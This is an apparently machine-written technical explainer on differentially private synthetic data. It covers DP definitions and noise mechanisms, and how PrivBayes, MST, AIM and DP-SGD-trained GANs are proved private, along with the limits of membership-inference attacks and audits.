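# Differentially private generative models for releasing synthetic data: what is proved, what is measured and what attacks reveal

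## Synthetic data, differential privacy and the three kinds of generator

Synthetic data are artificial records produced by a statistical model of real ones. Hospitals and statistics offices often cannot publish their patient files or census returns, even though outside researchers could make good use of them. They can instead fit a model, called a generator, to the real table and publish the rows it produces, which have the same columns and plausible values but do not describe actual people. Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, is the standard way to prove a limit on what such a release reveals about any one person.

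An older way to protect privacy in released data was to delete the names. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, recount the best-known failure of this method. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released state employees' health records without names or addresses, but with sex, ZIP code and date of birth. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge and matched it to the health records, at a total cost of $20. Six people in the city shared Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's ZIP code, so she could identify his record.

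Publishing only totals can also reveal information about individuals. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe an attacker who asks how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second count from the first reveals whether X has the trait.

### Why artificial records can still leak

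Although no row of a synthetic table belongs to a real person, the table can still reveal information about the people whose records trained the generator. Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) warn in *Synthetic Data*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute, that standard neural generators can memorise training records and reproduce them. Even without such copying, the aggregate patterns of a synthetic dataset can support inferences about people in the original, as Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to DP-fy Your Data*.

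The basic attack is membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training data. If a study enrolled only smokers, or only patients with one disease, learning that a person took part reveals that they smoke or have the disease, whereas learning that someone is in a national census reveals little because nearly everyone is.

Some practitioners check a release by measuring how close its rows lie to the real ones. Jordon and colleagues explain why this can mislead. A generator could pass the check by leaving gaps around the real records, and the gaps would then reveal where those records are. A synthetic row may also match a real person by coincidence, because the person is ordinary and the same row would have appeared without their data. Privacy in this sense is a property of the algorithm, so it can't be judged from the output alone. For example, if a program answers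 "35" when asked for an average age, nobody can tell whether that answer is private without knowing how the program produced it. A program that prints 35 whatever the data reveals nothing.

### The definition

A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the algorithm's random choices, with the data held fixed. For synthetic data, M is the whole process from the real table to whatever the organisation publishes. The condition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so including a person's record cannot make any output much more or much less likely.

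Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, which has two common meanings. Under add/remove, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under replace-one, both datasets have the same size, but one record has different contents. A replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition, which is why Ponomareva and colleagues describe a replace-one guarantee as about twice as strong at the same epsilon. The guarantees in two papers that both report an epsilon of 1 may therefore provide different levels of privacy. The definition of a record matters just as much. If each row is a hospital visit and a patient made ten visits, a row-level epsilon of 1 gives that patient only an epsilon of 10.

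Delta is an allowance beyond the epsilon bound, and it has to be very small. An algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability delta, and otherwise prints nothing, satisfies the definition with epsilon equal to zero. With 10,000 patients and a delta of 1/10,000, it would expose one patient's full record on average. Practitioners therefore set delta below one over the number of records, often far below.

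When δ = 0, epsilon limits how much a release can change an observer's odds that a particular record is in the data. For an observer who already knows every other record, Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the release as the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, which cannot exceed e^ε. At ε = 1 the multiplier is at most 2.72, so someone who starts at even odds ends at no more than 2.72 to 1, a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. By the same argument, the probability cannot fall below about 27%. An observer who knows less about the other records can do no better.

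| Epsilon (delta = 0) | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

Ted's blog tutorial, *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, says the numbers get scary at epsilon 5, where an attacker's suspicion can rise from 10% to 94%. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the field nonetheless considers values below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong. At 10, the bound on the attacker's odds guarantees almost nothing. If such a guarantee protects anyone, it is because real attackers know much less than the worst case assumes, and only experiments can show whether that is true.

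The same limit applies directly to membership inference. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack that wrongly labels 5% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 13.6% of members.

### Post-processing, composition and noise

Post-processing is the rule that nothing computed from a DP output alone can weaken its guarantee. DP suits synthetic data so well because of this rule. Once a generator has been trained with DP, its owner can draw a thousand rows from it or a billion, and recipients can train any model they like on those rows, without any further loss of privacy. The rule no longer applies if a program goes back to the original table, for example to look up the highest age.

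Composition describes how privacy loss accumulates when the same data are used repeatedly. Fioretto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company of 25 people that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires Rick, and then announces a new average of $505,000. Together, the two averages reveal that Rick earns $630,000. With DP releases, the total privacy loss has a known limit, because the epsilons add up, and so do the deltas. An organisation can fix a total, its privacy budget, and divide it among the steps of an algorithm. Simple addition overestimates the loss over many steps. A hundred steps at epsilon 0.1 sum to 10, whereas a sharper theorem called advanced composition gives about 5.9 with an added delta of 0.00001. Where the steps use separate groups of people, the total epsilon is the largest epsilon of any single step.

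The randomness usually comes from one of three mechanisms. Two of them add noise to numbers in proportion to the calculation's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result.

The Laplace mechanism achieves DP with δ = 0 by adding noise with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity. Suppose an agency publishes a table of counts in which each person falls into one cell. Under add/remove, one record changes one cell by 1, so at ε = 0.5 the noise has scale 2 and each count is off by 2 on average. That error hardly matters for a cell of 2,000 people but may make a cell of three useless. Under replace-one, a single change can lower one cell and raise another, so the noise scale has to double.

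The Gaussian mechanism adds bell-curve noise and needs a delta above zero. Its classical formula, for epsilon below 1, sets the standard deviation at √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ₂/ε. For a single count at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation is about 9.7, against 2.8 for Laplace noise. Gaussian noise does better on long lists of counts because it scales with Δ₂, the straight-line distance one record can move the list of answers, while Laplace noise scales with the sum of the changes. If one record adds 1 to each of k counts, the sum is k but the distance is only √k. At this delta, Gaussian noise is smaller from about a dozen counts onward, and generators that measure many tables of counts have far more than that.

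The exponential mechanism gives every option a score and picks one with probability proportional to exp(ε · score / 2Δ), so high-scoring options are more likely and no single record can change the probabilities by much. Fioretto and colleagues illustrate the need for it with the example of a seller whose three buyers will pay at most $1.00, $1.01 and $3.01. The best price is $3.01, but noise that raises it to $3.02 leaves the seller with no sales, so adding noise to the answer is the wrong approach. A generator typically uses the mechanism to choose which columns to measure together.

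### Two more scales: rho and mu

Epsilon and delta are awkward for tracking the total privacy loss over many rounds of Gaussian noise, so researchers often track it in another form of DP and convert to epsilon and delta at the end. One such form, zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), has a single parameter, rho (ρ). It requires the Rényi divergence of order α between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets to be at most ρα for every α above 1. Rényi divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The total rho for a series of steps is the sum of the rhos for each step.

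Gaussian DP, which has a parameter μ, requires that telling apart two datasets that differ in one person's record be at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 is centred at 0 or at μ. At μ = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 5% of non-members can identify at most 26% of members; at μ = 0.45, the limit is about 12%. When several mechanisms are run on the same data, their combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squares of their individual values.

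For Gaussian noise, ρ and μ are interchangeable. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and μ = Δ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so μ = √(2ρ). For example, a ρ of 0.1 is a μ of 0.45. The standard conversion to ε in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). It turns the same ρ into an ε of about 2.25 at a δ of 0.00001, though tighter conversions exist.

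The square-root rule does not hold for other kinds of noise. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that when only an algorithm's rho is known, the best general mu lies between √(πρ) and √(8ρ), where the upper bound is twice the Gaussian value. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) shows that some (ε, δ)-DP algorithms have no finite mu. Several leading generators combine Gaussian noise with exponential-mechanism choices, so a mu for their measurements alone does not necessarily hold for the whole method.

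### How each generator produces a record

Suppose the hospital's table has three columns: age band, smoking and diagnosis.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of arrows between columns, with a table of probabilities for each column given the columns that point to it. For example, arrows might run from age to smoking and from smoking to diagnosis. To make a record, the program draws an age band, such as 60 to 69, then draws "smoker" or "non-smoker" using the smoking rate in that band, and then draws a diagnosis using the probabilities for that smoking status. All these probabilities come from marginals, which are tables of counts over one, two or a few columns, and adding noise to the counts can make the probabilities private. The records lose any relationship that the arrows omit. In this network age affects diagnosis only through smoking, so a disease that is more common in old non-smokers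 than in young ones would appear equally often in both groups in the synthetic records.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no such tables to inspect. Its generator is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a row. A second network, the discriminator, receives real and generated rows and learns to tell them apart, while training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. After training, the owner needs only the generator, which produces synthetic rows from fresh random numbers. The generator never receives a real record and gets information about the data only through the discriminator, so private GANs tend to place their protection on the discriminator's side. They use either DP-SGD, which clips each record's influence on a training step and adds noise, or PATE, which trains models on separate parts of the data and passes on only noisy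 counts of their votes.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a real row into a short random code by computing a mean and a spread and drawing from the bell curve they describe. The decoder turns the code back into a row. Training rewards faithful reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from a standard bell curve. Because of that penalty, the owner knows which codes stand for plausible patients and can make a new record by drawing a code from the standard bell curve and decoding it. A VAE's decoder trains directly against real rows, unlike the generator in a GAN.

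### What the guarantee leaves out

DP does not hide facts about the population. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical database which shows that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a customer smokes may then raise the premium. This harms the customer, but DP does not count it as a breach of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that customer's record. DP compares what an observer believes after a release that includes a person's record with what the observer would have believed after a release that left it out. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies DP to the 2020 US census, calls this a posterior-to-posterior comparison. A generator that accurately reproduces the link between smoking and cancer will help people guess smokers' diagnoses, and no choice of epsilon can prevent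 this while keeping the link in the data.

Other people's records can also reveal facts about a person. Ponomareva and colleagues mention a family whose members each discuss one relative's illness. The effective epsilon for such a fact grows in proportion to the number of records that carry it. With five records and a stated ε of 1, the ceiling on an observer's confidence rises from 73% to 99.3%.

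DP protects unusual people as much as everyone else, which makes the synthetic data less accurate. In an example from Jordon and colleagues, a synthetic table of wealth will either misstate the figures for the very rich or risk revealing the one multi-billionaire in the data. Gary Howarth, who helped write the 2025 DP guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly says that small groups stand out more and may need more noise.

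### What a proof, a benchmark, an attack and an audit can show

A proof of DP holds for every dataset and every attacker, including attackers who use methods not yet invented, but it applies only to the algorithm as specified on paper. It does not cover a program that draws its noise incorrectly, or that reads a column's range from the real data without counting this against the privacy budget, even if the program's documentation cites the proof. Such errors are common enough that whole papers, including *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), are about finding them in DP libraries.

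A benchmark measures utility, or how well the synthetic data can replace the real data for tasks such as answering queries or training a classifier. Its results hold for the datasets and tasks tested. They are not evidence about privacy, since a generator that copied its training data would score very well.

A successful attack demonstrates a leak, at least for that generator and those records, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was weak. The result also depends heavily on what the attacker can access. A black-box attacker has only the synthetic data, while a white-box attacker also has the fitted model.

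An audit uses an attack to measure leakage. The auditor runs the algorithm many times with and without one chosen record, counts how often the attack guesses correctly, and uses that count to calculate a statistical lower bound on the true leakage, called the empirical epsilon. If this bound exceeds the claimed epsilon, the code or the proof is wrong. If it is below the claimed epsilon, the auditor has found no violation. Jordon and colleagues stress that such testing cannot prove DP, because the definition covers all pairs of neighbouring datasets and an auditor can test only a few.

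## What is proved for Bayesian networks and other models built from noisy counts

The simplest way to make a private synthetic table is to count the people in every possible combination of values across all the columns, add noise to each count and draw rows from the result. Each person falls into exactly one cell, so the privacy proof is short. But the output is useless because real tables have far more possible rows than people, so nearly every cell is empty and its noisy count is only noise. NIST's 2018 contest in private synthetic data used 1940 US census records with 98 columns. In *Winning the NIST Contest*, McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021) put the number of possible rows at about 5 × 10^205, while the practice file held about 661,000 people.

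Practical methods therefore count only small groups of columns. They follow a pattern called select-measure-generate. The program selects some marginals, measures them by adding noise to their counts, and generates rows from a model that fits the noisy counts. Only selection and measurement use the real records, so a privacy proof has to cover those two steps, and the guarantee then extends to the generated rows by post-processing.

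### What the noise does to a count

Suppose the hospital measures all three pairs of its columns (age band, smoking and diagnosis) under a total ρ of 0.1. Each pair gets a third of the budget, about 0.033. Adding or removing one patient changes one cell of each table by 1, so ρ = 1/(2σ²) gives noise with a standard deviation of √15, or about 3.9, per cell.

That is an error of about 0.1% in a cell of 3,000 people, but in a cell of 5 the noise is nearly as large as the count. The noisy count for that cell falls below zero about one time in ten, and the noisy count for an empty cell exceeds 5 equally often. This makes it hard to tell a rare combination from one that never occurs.

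The noise grows with the square root of the number of tables. The 98 census columns form 4,753 pairs, and measuring them all under the same ρ would add noise with a standard deviation of about 154 to every cell. Measuring only 97 pairs, just enough to connect all the columns, reduces it to 22. Choosing the right 97 therefore helps a lot, but a choice that depends on the real data also reveals something about them, so it must use part of the privacy budget.

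### PrivBayes

Cormode, Procopiuc and colleagues (2014), in *Privbayes*, make this choice by building a Bayesian network. PrivBayes uses half of its ε to choose the network's arrows and the other half for the counts. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) places the method between models that miss combinations of columns and models whose counts are overwhelmed by noise. PrivBayes has become a common baseline. Bao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy via Bayesian Networks*, describe a version that was entered in the NIST contest.

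To choose the arrows, the program places the columns one at a time. It picks the first at random and gives it no parents, so no arrows point to it. In each of the remaining d − 1 rounds, where d is the number of columns, it lists every unplaced column with every permitted set of parents among the columns already placed. It scores each combination and picks one with the exponential mechanism, which uses ε/(2(d − 1)) of the privacy budget. Parents always come from earlier rounds, so the arrows cannot form a loop.

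The natural score is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the parents' values reduce uncertainty about the column. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the network's approximation equals a fixed quantity minus the sum of these scores, so higher scores mean a closer fit. Choosing the highest score at each step gives the best possible network when each column may have only one parent, but it is only a heuristic when more are allowed.

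Mutual information is a poor fit for the exponential mechanism because it is too sensitive. With n records, replacing one can change the mutual information of two yes/no columns by slightly more than log₂(n)/n. PrivBayes can instead use a substitute that compares the real joint distribution of a column X and its parents Π with the distribution that would hold if they were independent:

R(X, Π) = ½ Σ |Pr[x, π] − Pr[x] · Pr[π]|

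The sum runs over all combinations of values. One replaced record changes R by at most 3/n + 2/n², without the logarithm.

The difference is large. For example, two yes/no columns that are each split evenly and agree in 81% of records have a mutual information of 0.30 bits and an R of 0.31. With mutual information as the score, in a table of 10,000 records and 20 columns at ε = 1, the mechanism is about 14 times as likely to pick this pair as a pair of unrelated columns. If the round also has 99 unrelated candidates, the mechanism picks the related pair only 13% of the time. With R, the ratio is about 800,000 and the mechanism almost always picks the related pair. For tables with only yes/no columns, PrivBayes has another substitute with a sensitivity of 1/n, but it takes too long to compute when columns have many values.

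The program must also set how many parents a column may have. More parents capture more of the data's structure but spread the same people over more cells. PrivBayes requires the average count in a cell to be at least θ times the average noise, which limits a table to nε/(4dθ) cells. With θ = 5, the limit in the example is 25 cells, enough for a yes/no column with three yes/no parents. At ε = 0.1 the limit falls to 2.5 cells, so no column can have a parent. Applying the rule uses no privacy budget, because PrivBayes treats the number of records as public and the other quantities do not come from the data.

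After placing the arrows, the program counts each column together with its parents and adds Laplace noise. Each of the d tables gets ε/(2d) of the privacy budget. PrivBayes uses the replace-one definition, so the sensitivity is 2 and the noise has scale 4d/ε. In the example, the average error is 80 people per cell. The program then sets negative counts to zero, rescales each table to sum to one, and computes the probability of each value given the parents' values. It draws each record one column at a time, in the order it placed the columns.

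The d − 1 choices, each satisfying ε/(2(d − 1))-DP, together satisfy ε/2-DP by composition, and so do the d noisy tables, each satisfying ε/(2d)-DP. The network and the noisy tables together therefore satisfy ε-DP with δ = 0. Cleaning up the tables and drawing records use only the network and the noisy tables, so the synthetic data have the same guarantee by post-processing.

The privacy guarantee holds even if a run chooses useless parents, so it doesn't show that the network is accurate. Theorems about accuracy need further assumptions. *Statistical Theory of Differentially Private Marginal-based Data Synthesis Algorithms* (2023), for example, assumes that the real distribution is itself a Bayesian network of a restricted form.

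### Fitting one model to counts that disagree

Apart from the clean-up, PrivBayes treats each noisy table as if it were correct. Noisy tables that share a column usually contradict each other. McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon show this with two tables of 1,000 census records, sex by labour-force status and labour-force status by school attendance. After they added noise with a standard deviation of 50, one cell had a count of −21. The first table implied that 443 people were outside the labour force and the second implied 458, while the true number was 347.

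Private-PGM, a fitting tool from *Graphical-model based estimation and inference for differential privacy* (2019), resolves such conflicts by looking for a single distribution over complete rows. It chooses the distribution p that minimises

Σ ‖M_C(p) − y_C‖²

where y_C is the noisy table for a group of columns C, M_C(p) is the same table computed from p, and the sum runs over all the measured tables. In the census example, the fitted tables agree on 437 people outside the labour force and the negative count becomes zero. The total absolute error falls from 251 to 213 in one table and from 295 to 272 in the other.

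The fitted model can also estimate tables that nobody measured. In the four-cell table of sex by school attendance, it estimates 122 men in school, close to the true 114, but 219 women, more than double the true 103. McKenna and colleagues still call this estimate reasonable given the heavy noise.

Many distributions may fit the noisy tables equally well. Private-PGM chooses the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no relationships beyond those the measured tables imply. As *Relaxed Marginal Consistency for Differentially Private Query Answering* (2021) explains, the probability of a row in such a model is proportional to a product of factors, each involving only one group of columns. In the census example, one factor covers sex and labour-force status, and the other covers labour-force status and school attendance. The program can therefore store one number for each cell in the measured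 tables instead of one for every possible row. Fitting the model uses only the noisy counts, so it causes no further privacy loss.

### MST

Private-PGM lets a designer concentrate on which tables to measure. NIST-MST, which won the final round of the NIST contest, chose its tables by studying the practice file of Colorado records, which the rules treated as public. Most organisations have no such file, so McKenna and colleagues wrote a general version, MST, that selects its tables privately. The name stands for maximum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the columns without a loop and has the highest total score. MST divides its total ρ into thirds.

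1. It counts the values in each single column and adds Gaussian noise, using the first ρ/3. It merges values whose noisy counts are below three standard deviations of the noise into one "other" category.
2. It selects pairs of columns, using another ρ/3. For each pair, it works out the table that the noisy single-column counts would imply if the two columns were independent. The pair's score is the sum of the absolute differences between that table and the real one. The exponential mechanism then picks d − 1 pairs, one at a time, and each pick must join two groups of columns that earlier picks left unconnected.
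3. It counts those d − 1 pairs and adds Gaussian noise, using the last ρ/3.
4. Private-PGM fits a model to all the noisy counts and produces the rows.

MST scores pairs by the simpler distance in step 2 because adding or removing a person changes it by at most 1. One side of the comparison is an estimate from counts that are already noisy, so only the other side depends on the real records. NIST-MST used mutual information instead, and *SoK* (2026), a paper on reconstruction attacks, incorrectly describes MST as doing the same.

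The proof again adds up the zCDP parameters of the steps. Each Gaussian step has a parameter of exactly ρ/3. Each choice by the exponential mechanism with parameter ε′ satisfies (ε′²/8)-zCDP, so setting ε′ to √(8ρ/(3(d − 1))) makes the total for the d − 1 choices ρ/3. The whole algorithm therefore satisfies ρ-zCDP.

The MST paper defines the exponential mechanism with probabilities proportional to exp(ε′ · score), but the privacy loss it states, ε′²/8, belongs to the usual form, exp(ε′ · score/2). Code that followed the definition literally would use four times the intended privacy budget on selection, bringing its total to 2ρ. For its final ranking, NIST relied on expert review of each entry's source code as well as written proofs. Entries on the provisional leaderboard had no such check, so a team could have topped it by submitting the real data.

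When there are many records, pairs selected privately seem nearly as good as pairs selected without privacy. On 293,999 census records from Arizona at ε = 0.3, the tree that MST chose had 96% of the total mutual information of the best possible tree, compared with 12% for a random tree.

MST also adds less noise than PrivBayes. With 20 columns, ε = 1 and a δ of 0.00001, the standard conversion gives a ρ of about 0.021, and the noise on each cell of a pair table has a standard deviation of about 37, compared with 113 in PrivBayes. Part of the gap arises because MST uses the add/remove definition of neighbouring datasets, while PrivBayes uses replace-one. Under replace-one with the same ρ, MST's standard deviation would be about 52. Most of the remaining difference comes from MST's use of Gaussian noise, which has an advantage when there are many tables but requires a δ above zero.

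### AIM

MST always measures d − 1 pairs of columns, whatever the budget and whatever the data's users want to study. It never measures three columns together, so it misses patterns that appear only in combinations of three. AIM, the Adaptive and Iterative Mechanism (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022), adapts to both the budget and the users' needs. It builds on an earlier algorithm, MWEM+PGM, which repeatedly measures a marginal that the current model fits badly and then refits the model. A user of AIM supplies a workload, a list of the marginals that matter with a weight for each.

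AIM first measures the single columns, at a cost of less than 6% of the total ρ, and fits a model in which all columns are independent. In each later round, the candidates are the marginals in the workload and every smaller marginal contained in one of them. Smaller tables have more people per cell, so they may be worth measuring even when the user asked for a larger one. AIM gives a candidate r the score

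w_r · (‖M_r(D) − M_r(p)‖₁ − √(2/π) · σ · n_r)

where M_r(D) is the real table of counts, M_r(p) is the current model's version of it, n_r is the number of cells and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in this round. The first term in the brackets adds up the model's errors over all the cells. The second is the total error to expect from a fresh measurement, since Gaussian noise has an average size of √(2/π) · σ, or about 0.8σ. The difference is the improvement to expect from measuring the table. The weight w_r is higher for tables that share more columns with the workload.

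Suppose that σ is 20 and two candidate tables have equal weight. One has 100 cells and a total error of 1,000, and the other has 10 cells and a total error of 400. Measuring the larger table would add an expected error of about 1,600, so AIM scores it 1,000 − 1,600 = −600. The smaller table scores 400 − 160 = 240, so AIM is more likely to select it. MWEM+PGM subtracts only the number of cells, which gives scores of 900 for the larger table and 390 for the smaller. It would therefore tend to use its privacy budget on a measurement less accurate than its existing estimate.

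In each round, the program picks a candidate with the exponential mechanism, measures it with Gaussian noise and refits the model with Private-PGM. Measurement uses 90% of the round's privacy budget. The remaining 10% is enough for selection because each score sums over a whole table and can therefore tolerate more noise than a single cell.

AIM also adjusts how much of the privacy budget each round uses. If measuring a table changes the model's version of it by no more than the expected noise, the round added little information, so AIM doubles the selection parameter and halves σ for the next round. That round then uses four times as much of the budget. Larger tables become worth measuring because the expected noise is smaller. The starting settings allow for 16 rounds per column, but AIM normally runs far fewer.

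These adjustments complicate the proof. Each round uses ε_t²/8 + 1/(2σ_t²) of the privacy budget, where ε_t is its selection parameter and σ_t is its noise level, and both may depend on the noisy results of earlier rounds. The basic composition theorem assumes that these amounts are fixed in advance. AIM therefore relies on a privacy filter, a result that lets a program choose each amount as it runs, provided that the total never exceeds a preset limit. Before each new round, AIM checks whether the remaining budget covers more than two rounds at the current settings. If it does not, AIM uses all of the remaining budget on one final round and stops. The total then equals ρ, so AIM satisfies ρ-zCDP. AIM decides whether to raise the budget per round by comparing two fitted models, which uses no privacy budget because it doesn't involve the real records.

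AIM is still in use four years later. *PRISMA* (2026), a method for synthesising in-car telemetry, generates data with AIM because AIM did best in an earlier benchmark.

### How large the model can get

Private-PGM does not have to store every possible row, but its memory use depends on how the measured tables overlap as well as on their size. The overlap can be drawn as a graph with a line between every two columns that appear in the same table. In MST this graph is a tree, so the fitting program can pass totals from one table to the next along the branches and never has to handle more than two columns at once.

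The problem is harder when the measured pairs of columns form a loop. Suppose the hospital adds a column for the ward and measures age with smoking, smoking with diagnosis, diagnosis with ward, and ward with age. To keep the four tables consistent, the program has to work with groups of three columns, such as age, smoking and diagnosis, although nobody measured three columns together. These groups are called cliques, and the program links them in a junction tree. If it measures every pair of columns, the only clique contains every column, and the model again needs a number for every possible row.

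Cliques grow very quickly when columns have many values. With 100 values per column and eight bytes per number, the sizes are:

| Columns in the clique | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10^6 | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | 10^8 | 800 megabytes |
| 5 | 10^10 | 80 gigabytes |

AIM limits the junction tree to 80 megabytes by default. At 100 values per column, that leaves room for about ten cliques of three columns and none of four. The program ignores any candidate that would take the model over the limit. The limit also rises as the privacy budget is used, so when half the budget is used, the model may fill only 40 megabytes. The check uses only the public column sizes and the earlier choices, so it uses no privacy budget. PrivBayes draws records directly from its network and needs no junction tree, but its limit on table size is usually much tighter. In the example above,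 it is 25 cells.

A larger privacy budget does not remove this memory limit. A hospital with millions of records and a large ε might measure many large tables accurately and still lack the memory to fit one model to all of them. It can merge values so that the columns have fewer possible values. NIST-MST replaced the census wage column, which had ten million possible values, with one column of 52 values for the approximate amount and another of 8 values for the pattern of the last two digits.

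Another way to avoid large cliques is to require less consistency. PrivSyn, a method that does not use Private-PGM, requires only that tables agree on the columns they share. Such tables can still be impossible to satisfy together. For example, with three yes/no columns, the table for each pair could show that the two columns always differ and that half the people answer yes in each. These tables agree on every shared column, but no record fits all three, because at least two of any three yes/no answers must be the same. Private-PGM always produces tables that some distribution could have, which is why it needs the large cliques.

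### What the proofs assume

All three proofs assume that the possible values of each column are public. If a program reads them from the data instead, a single patient aged 107 may create a category that would not otherwise exist. A release listing that category would be impossible without the patient's record, so no finite ε can cover it with δ = 0, even if noise is added to the counts. Audits have found this kind of metadata leakage in working code. In the NIST contest, the organisers supplied a range for every column, and McKenna and colleagues used public census documentation to narrow the ranges. The supplied range for education allowed 100 codes, but the documentation listed only 13.

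The methods also need columns with a limited number of values, so an organisation has to divide ages, wages or blood pressures into bins. The bin boundaries must come from public knowledge or from a DP calculation included in the privacy budget. NIST-MST based its wage categories on the Colorado practice file. Its guarantee covers the people in the final test files, from Arizona and Vermont, but not those in the Colorado file.

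Settings such as the number of rounds raise the same problem. MWEM+PGM and two related methods, RAP and GEM, require this number in advance, and the best value varies with the dataset. In the AIM paper, McKenna and colleagues point out that the published results for RAP and GEM came from tuning it on the real data without accounting for the privacy loss. This may be acceptable in a research comparison, but a hospital that chose its settings this way could not claim the stated ε for its release.

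PrivBayes treats the number of records as public, which is consistent with the replace-one definition. Under the add/remove definition used by MST and AIM, the number is confidential, and the program has to estimate it from noisy counts. A synthetic table with exactly as many rows as the real one would reveal it.

The proofs assume that the noise is a real number with unlimited precision. A computer can represent only some numbers, with uneven gaps between them, so a program may produce a certain noisy count from one dataset but never from its neighbour. Anyone who saw that count could rule out the neighbour. The danger is greatest when an organisation publishes the noisy counts or the fitted model, because synthetic rows contain only whole records and hide most of the counts' digits. Careful implementations use versions of the Laplace and Gaussian distributions that produce only whole numbers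 and have their own proofs.

The proofs also assume that each person has only one record. With several records per person, the guarantee weakens faster in zCDP than in the simple ε accounting, because ρ grows with the square of the sensitivity. For a patient with ten visits in the table, a stated ρ of 0.1 becomes 10, and ε at a δ of 0.00001 rises from about 2.25 to about 31. The hospital can avoid this by combining each patient's visits into one row, or by capping the number of visits per patient and increasing the noise to match.

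## What is proved for generative adversarial networks, and which of them have no proof

PrivBayes, MST and AIM use the real records only when they select or measure a table. A GAN uses them at every step of the discriminator's training, which can run to thousands or even millions of steps. To prove DP for a GAN, its designer has to limit what each step can reveal and then add up those limits over all the steps.

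Most GANs with a differential privacy (DP) proof use DP-SGD, which adds noise to the discriminator's gradients during training. PATE-GAN instead uses noisy votes from teacher discriminators. Other GANs described as private have no DP proof, and the evidence for their privacy comes from experiments with particular attacks.

### Adding noise to the discriminator

Training a neural network involves repeated small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each training record, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight so that the network does better on that record. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits the size of these gradients and adds random noise to their sum. One step of the discriminator's training works as follows.

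1. The program picks each real record with a small probability q, the sampling rate.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each picked record. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program scales it down to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to adjust the discriminator's weights.

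Clipping limits each patient's gradient to a length of at most C, so adding or removing one patient changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Otherwise, a patient with extreme values could produce a gradient of any length, which no fixed amount of noise would hide.

Next, the generator makes rows from random numbers, the discriminator scores them, and the program adjusts the generator's weights to raise the scores. This step uses both networks' weights and fresh random numbers, but no real records. The generator is therefore post-processing of the noisy discriminator, and *Private GANs, Revisited* (2023) gives this as the reason the generator's gradients need no clipping or noise. The generated rows feed into the next discriminator step, but composition theorems allow each step to depend on the results of earlier ones.

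The guarantee holds even against someone who obtains both networks. It fails if information from the real data reaches the generator by another route, for example if the program stops training when the synthetic rows best match the real ones.

### Counting the budget over every step

If every step used every record, each step would have a μ of 1/σ. By the square-root rule, 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 1 would have a μ of 100, which is no protection at all. Sampling makes an enormous difference, because a patient's record takes part in only a fraction q of the steps and an observer cannot tell which ones. A central-limit formula for Gaussian DP estimates the total over T steps as

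μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

With a sampling rate of 0.01, 10,000 steps and a noise multiplier of 1, this is 0.01 × 100 × √1.72, or about 1.3. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, give the standard formula for converting μ to ε and δ:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. At a δ of 0.00001, the solution is an ε of about 6. Longer training raises ε quickly, and more noise lowers it:

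| Steps (sampling rate 0.01) | Noise multiplier | μ | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.66 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 6 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 2.6 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.53 | 2.1 |

At a μ of 1.3, an attacker who wrongly flags 5% of non-members can identify at most about 37% of members.

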